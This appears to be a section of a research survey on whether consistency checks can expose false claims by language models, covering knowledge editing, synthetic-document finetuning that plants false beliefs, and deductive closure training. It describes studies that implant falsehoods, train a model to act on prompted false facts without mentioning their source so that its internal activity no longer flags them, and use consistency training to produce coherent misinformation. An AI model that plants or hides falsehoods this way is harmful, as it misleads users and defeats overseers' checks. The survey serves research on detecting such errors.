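The model may have learned almost nothing about Oosthuizen and be guessing "American" because many golfers are. A question about the 2010 Open can expose the guess if the model has separately learned that a South African won it. Otherwise, the model will guess about the tournament too. A model that guesses "American" 60% of the time, whoever the golfer is, will contradict a right guess as often as a wrong one, so a conflict has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that the answer is false.

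The model may also have learned the right answer but given a different one, perhaps because someone told it to lie. Implied questions should work best here, because the model can still retrieve accurate facts about the tournament and Mossel Bay, and some of them contradict the claim. But whatever caused the first false answer, such as the instruction to lie, may also affect the answers to the implied questions.

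A false claim may also pass the check because the model learned both the claim and its consequences from the same texts, so its answers are consistent. To catch the error, the examiner has to find a consequence that those texts never mentioned and that the model learned the truth about elsewhere.

It is hard to tell which of these has happened with an ordinary mistake. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a false fact in a model and then asking the model about the fact's consequences.

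### Editing one fact at a time

*Knowledge editing* changes a model's answer to one question, for example by making it name Rome as the capital of France. In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues published RippleEdits, a test of whether such edits carry over to related facts. A model edited to say that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, for instance, should also say that he is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. The editing methods of the time often failed to make these further changes. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better.

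MQuAKE, another test from 2023, asks questions that combine an edited fact with others. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister instead of Boris Johnson, the prime minister's wife should become Akshata Murthy. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) ran part of this test on Llama 2 7B, using made-up edits. After ten edits, the model gave the answer implied by the edits for 0.7% of the questions with ordinary fine-tuning (further training) and 11.1% with MEMIT, which changes the model's weights directly. After 1,000 edits, the figures were 4.1% with fine-tuning and 0.6% with MEMIT.

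A model can repeat a planted fact without adopting what follows from it, which makes such facts the easiest falsehoods for an implication check to catch. But not all of the roughly 90% of questions that the model got "wrong" reveal a conflict. Questions that combine facts are hard for a small model anyway, so some wrong answers may have had nothing to do with the edit.

A true edit would cause the same problem. *Knowledge updating* teaches a model facts that have changed, and *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) points out that a model cannot distinguish true updates from false ones when they contradict its earlier knowledge. A check on a newly updated model could therefore reject a correct answer naming the new prime minister because the model still names the previous one's wife as the prime minister's spouse.

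### Planting a fact along with its consequences

In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) use a slower method that plants falsehoods more thoroughly. They start with a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the false claim is true. A language model then plans and writes thousands of documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages. The researchers train the target model on these documents as if they were ordinary text.

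Researchers taught Claude 3.5 Haiku several false claims, including that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F and that twelve countries were bidding to host the 2034 World Cup, when Saudi Arabia was the only bidder. They also taught it that gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law. Haiku then solved physics problems with the wrong law, so its answers were consistent with the false claim. But when the researchers showed it descriptions of both laws and asked which was more likely to be true, it chose the right one.

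Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this more systematically in *Believe It or Not*. They planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and compared the document method with AlphaEdit, an editing method like MEMIT. They also compared it with a system prompt, a set of instructions given to the model before the conversation. They had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each false fact and used the most effective one.

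They then asked about consequences in three ways, illustrated here with the cake example:

- **Causal implications.** What safety rules about temperature apply in commercial bakeries? These questions never mention the false fact.
- **Fermi estimates.** Roughly how much does a bakery spend on maintaining equipment? Hotter ovens should wear out sooner.
- **Practical tasks.** Write the code for a smart oven.

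Another model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one better. Models with a system prompt generally gave answers that fitted the false fact. So did models trained on documents, except when the fact was blatantly false. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often planting one consequence of a fact without the rest.

The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4 spend four turns trying to argue each model out of the false fact by pointing out contradictions it created. Models that had the fact only from a system prompt often gave it up, but models that had learned it from training documents usually kept it, and often argued back with supporting details from the invented world. Claude had been told that the fact was false, an advantage that the examiner in an implication check doesn't have.

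Extra reasoning rarely helped either. The researchers prompted Qwen3 32B to think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens, but its position changed in at most 10% of its reasoning. In one case, its output included the usual advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still ended with 450°F.

An experiment by Slocum and colleagues helps explain where coherent errors come from. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. More varied documents made little difference to how the model answered direct questions about the false fact, but made it much more likely to apply the fact when answering questions about its consequences. A popular misconception also appears in many kinds of text, so a model may learn it in a similar way.

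Training also instilled a false answer more firmly when the model had given it a higher probability beforehand. On most measures, this prior probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts. This is a problem for implication checks because a model's own mistakes are usually answers to which it gives a high probability. Across several families of models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the false facts were as firmly established in the larger models as in the smaller ones, or more so.

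These experiments are a harder test for a check than most real errors would be. Few mistakes are supported by 40,000 documents, and the universe contexts spelled out many of the consequences in advance. For instance, an examiner could expose a false inverse cube law of gravity by asking whether a year is still the same length, but a universe context can supply an explanation that removes the conflict. The judged questions also weren't strict implications, since a bakery's maintenance budget doesn't follow logically from its oven temperature. And the judge skipped ambiguous responses, so its scores don't measure the share of false claims that a check would miss.

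A planted fact doesn't always change a model's related beliefs so consistently. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* tested related beliefs, such as whether astronomy textbooks will need updating if someone has discovered a new planet. In a model with 3 billion parameters, these beliefs shifted in the expected direction, but so did some unrelated ones. A model with 8 billion parameters kept the unrelated beliefs steadier but didn't always change the related ones much. An implication check may therefore still find contradictions between a planted fact and the model's other beliefs.

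### Models that have been told to lie

An instruction to lie leaves the model's knowledge intact. Pacchiardi and colleagues showed in 2023 that software can detect many lies told under such instructions by asking the model a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions and passing the answers to a simple classifier. The method works because lying changes how a model answers in general. It doesn't require the false story to contradict itself, so its success isn't evidence of how consistent the story is.

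Cohen and colleagues' examiners caught most of the false claims that models had made up on request, but each was a single claim rather than a story that had to stay consistent under questioning.

In Slocum and colleagues' study, models given a false fact in a system prompt applied it to code, causal questions and estimates, so an ordinary implied question would often have missed the error. Their answers changed when the researchers added an instruction to answer from common sense and first principles, or when another model argued with them. Similarly, a model openly told to pretend that the fact was true did well on ordinary questions about it but poorly when told to examine its own reasoning.

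The researchers also trained a model on conversations in which a system prompt called the facts false and told the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed that prompt, the model stopped giving the false answers. Labelling the training documents as false, without telling the model to pretend, protected it much less. The labels weakened only the blatant falsehoods, and the model still learned the plausible ones.

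An examiner who controls the system prompt can therefore ask the implied questions in a session without it, but someone using a company's chatbot can't, because the company's system prompt is in every session.

When a false fact comes from the prompt, an unmodified model often reveals this by mentioning the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train Qwen3-8B not to do this. They generated documents about thousands of false facts and trained the model to follow a marked fact with a document that assumed it was true. They then put new false facts in the same place and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning where they came from.

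On simple questions, the unmodified model did this 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. On causal implications and Fermi estimates, the trained model used most types of false fact nearly as often as models trained on documents about that fact. The exception was false facts about events too recent for Qwen's original training, which the trained model tended to attribute to the prompt.

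When the researchers asked the trained model whether it was sure and then told it that authoritative sources disagreed, it gave up the false fact more often than the models trained on documents did. A second round of training, which rewarded the model for acting on the fact without citing the prompt, made it more persistent. The researchers caution that this round trained the model directly on the behaviour they were measuring, so a high score afterwards is harder to interpret.

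An implication check depends more on how a model behaves than on how that behaviour is interpreted. One trained model, given any of a large range of false facts in its instructions, can answer questions about the consequences as if the fact were true. Examining the model's internal activity doesn't necessarily reveal the error. Researchers decoded this activity into words while the model answered. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared when the unmodified model read a false fact, but in the trained model they appeared no more often than with a true one.

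### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers can also train for consistency to make a model more accurate. The deductive closure training of Akyürek and colleagues has the model check its own statements and then learn from the result:

1. The model writes a statement, called a seed, or receives one from the researchers.
2. It writes further statements that the seed implies or contradicts.
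3. It estimates the probability that each statement is true.
4. Software finds the most probable set of verdicts in which a true seed has only true implications and false contradictions.
5. The researchers train the model on the statements marked as true. For fact-checking tasks, they also train it to label the others false.

The example below uses invented probabilities. The seed is the claim that the American golfer Louis Oosthuizen won the 2010 Open. In the middle column, the model has fairly accurate information about the tournament. In the last column, the claim is a coherent error.

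| | Accurate on the tournament | Coherent error |
|---|---|---|
| Seed is true | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| "An American won the 2010 Open" | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| "A South African won the 2010 Open" | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Best score if the seed is true | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.49 |
| Best score if the seed is false | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.22 | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.32 |

In the first case, the software rejects the seed, and the model learns that a South African won. In the second, the software accepts the seed, much as a weighted solver keeps a high-confidence error, and the model then trains on both the mistake and the claim that follows from it.

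Akyürek and colleagues prove that a simplified version raises the chance of a right answer under two conditions. The model must answer at least a share *p* of the seed questions correctly, and seeing a correct seed answer must make a correct answer to the next question at least 1 ÷ *p* times as likely. The required factor is 1.25 if the model gets about 80% of its seeds right, but 3.3 on a subject where it gets only 30% right. The guarantee is therefore weakest on subjects where a model has learned misconceptions.

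Without any outside labels, the training raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on CREAK from 71.7% to 83.5%. Training only on seeds that the model already rated as probable reached 80.0%, so much of the gain didn't need implications. Keeping the implications and contradictions but skipping the consistency step gave 77.5%. Each of these averages comes from three runs and has a margin of several points, so the ranking is less certain than it looks.

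The researchers also tested 250 pairs of similar statements, one true and one false. In one pair, the statements were that the actress Zendaya grew up in the United States and that she grew up in Scotland. The researchers report how often the model called both statements true and how often it judged both correctly. The other two columns in this table follow from those figures and the overall accuracy. All values are percentages of pairs.

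| Training | Both correct | Both called true | Both called false | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 34.4 | 18.4 | 10.4 |
| Seeds only | 47.6 | 20.4 | 28.8 | 3.2 |
| With contradictions | 47.6 | 12.0 | 36.8 | 3.6 |
| With implications and contradictions | 49.6 | 19.2 | 27.6 | 3.6 |

Adding contradictions to the seeds made the model much less likely to affirm both statements, but its accuracy stayed at 72%. The model had mostly switched from labeling both true to labeling both false. This made it more coherent by the paper's measure, although it was no better at identifying which statement was right.

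Still, the full method doesn't seem to have weakened the check on these pairs. Suppose an examiner had rejected each statement the model affirmed if the model also affirmed its opposite. Before training, this would have rejected 77% of the false claims and 48% of the true ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.6. After training with implications and contradictions, it would have rejected 84% of the false claims and 28% of the true ones, a ratio of 3.0. The model had become more accurate as well as more consistent, so it contradicted fewer of its true claims.

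The check becomes less useful when a model's answers become more consistent but not more accurate, as roughly happened with the REFLEX system described earlier. For example, a question might produce a conflict for 50% of false claims and 5% of true ones. If training then removes four-fifths of both kinds of conflict without correcting any claims, the likelihood ratio of a rejection stays at 10, but recall falls from 50% to 10%. Agreement becomes nearly worthless as evidence, because it is now only 1.1 times as likely with a true claim as with a false one, down from 1.9 times.

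People can also use the method to plant coherent errors on purpose. The researchers took made-up edits from MQuAKE, treated the false seed statements as true, and trained the model on what followed from them. With ten edits, the best version gave the answers the edits required to 41.7% of the questions, compared with 0.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers warn that people could use the technique to make models produce logically consistent misinformation.

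### Why agreement is weak support

Philosophers have long argued over whether statements are more likely to be true when they fit together. In 1946, C. I. Lewis gave the example of several unreliable witnesses who tell the same story. If they haven't spoken to one another, the best explanation of their agreement is often that the story is true.

Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), and Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), used probability theory to work out what this argument requires. The witnesses have to be independent, and each has to be at least somewhat reliable, since agreement among people whose reports have no connection with the facts is not evidence that they are right. Both books prove that even when these conditions hold, no general measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of reports is the more probable one.

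A model's answers meet these conditions only in part, because they all come from the same model. It may have learned about the golfer and the tournament from different texts, and to that extent one answer can support the other. But their agreement adds nothing if both came from a single mistaken article. Wittgenstein compared this kind of confirmation to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true.

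A small calculation shows how much shared mistakes matter. Let *c* be the share of false claims that are coherent errors, and assume that the model affirms their consequences as readily as those of true claims. For other false claims, let *r* be the chance of agreement on one question divided by the chance of agreement when the claim is true. If these answers are otherwise independent, *n* agreeing answers in a row are more likely with a true claim than with a false one by a factor of

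1 ÷ (c + (1 − c) × rⁿ)

As *n* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the factor approaches 1 ÷ *c*. The table uses agreement rates of 95% for true claims and 50% for false claims that aren't coherent errors.

| Agreeing answers | No coherent errors | 20% coherent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 25 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 613 | 5.0 |

If half of a model's claims are false and a fifth of those are coherent errors, a claim that passes ten questions still has about a one in six chance of being false. A hundred more questions would barely change that chance, but information from a different source, such as a reliable reference work, would. A second model helps only if it didn't learn the same mistake from the same texts.

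Nobody has measured *c* directly, but it may be large enough to matter, because most of the false claims that passed in Cohen and colleagues' sample came with other wrong answers.

### True claims that mislead

Some fact-checking systems translate a claim into logical notation and accept it if it follows from verified facts. *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) raises another objection to this use of logic, which is that a claim can pass the test and still mislead people.

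Suppose a database records that tariffs for France will go up 10%. It follows logically that tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%, because "A or B" is true whenever A is. But most readers would take this to mean that other countries might face higher tariffs, and nothing in the database supports that. Similarly, "It is possible that tariffs for France will go up" follows from the fact that they will, but it suggests that they might not.

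Chan and colleagues propose having a language model list the inferences that readers would probably draw from a claim. Software would then test each inference logically, and the claim's score would depend on how many passed. They argue that a model's human-like departures from logic are useful for listing these inferences, and that training models to follow formal logic strictly could remove them.

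The best reply is that a claim can mislead people without being false. A claim that follows from true premises is true, so a system that establishes this has done what a test for falsehood should do. Checking whether readers will misunderstand the claim requires a separate test. Chan and colleagues partly accept this, since they describe their proposal as a complement to formal logic.

The paper considers adding a second criterion, so that claims must pass both tests, but argues that this would reject acceptable inferences that aren't logically valid. For example, people told that the US Federal Reserve may raise interest rates reasonably infer that it may not. The paper's own proposal has a similar problem. A reader told that the Fed may raise rates will draw that inference, the logical test will reject it, and an accurate claim will lose points. The paper reports no experiment that would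 show how often this happens.

The objection applies only indirectly to implication checks, which have no verified premises and so can't establish soundness. A claim that is true but misleading will normally pass an implication check, because everything it implies is also true.

The meaning of "if" affects how the questions should be written. In formal logic, a true statement A implies "if A is false, then B", whatever B is. A model that calls Oosthuizen South African would therefore also have to accept that if he isn't South African, the moon is made of cheese. Nearly anyone would reject that, and so would a model trained on ordinary human writing. An examiner who generated questions this way would reject true claims because the model interpreted "if" in its everyday sense.
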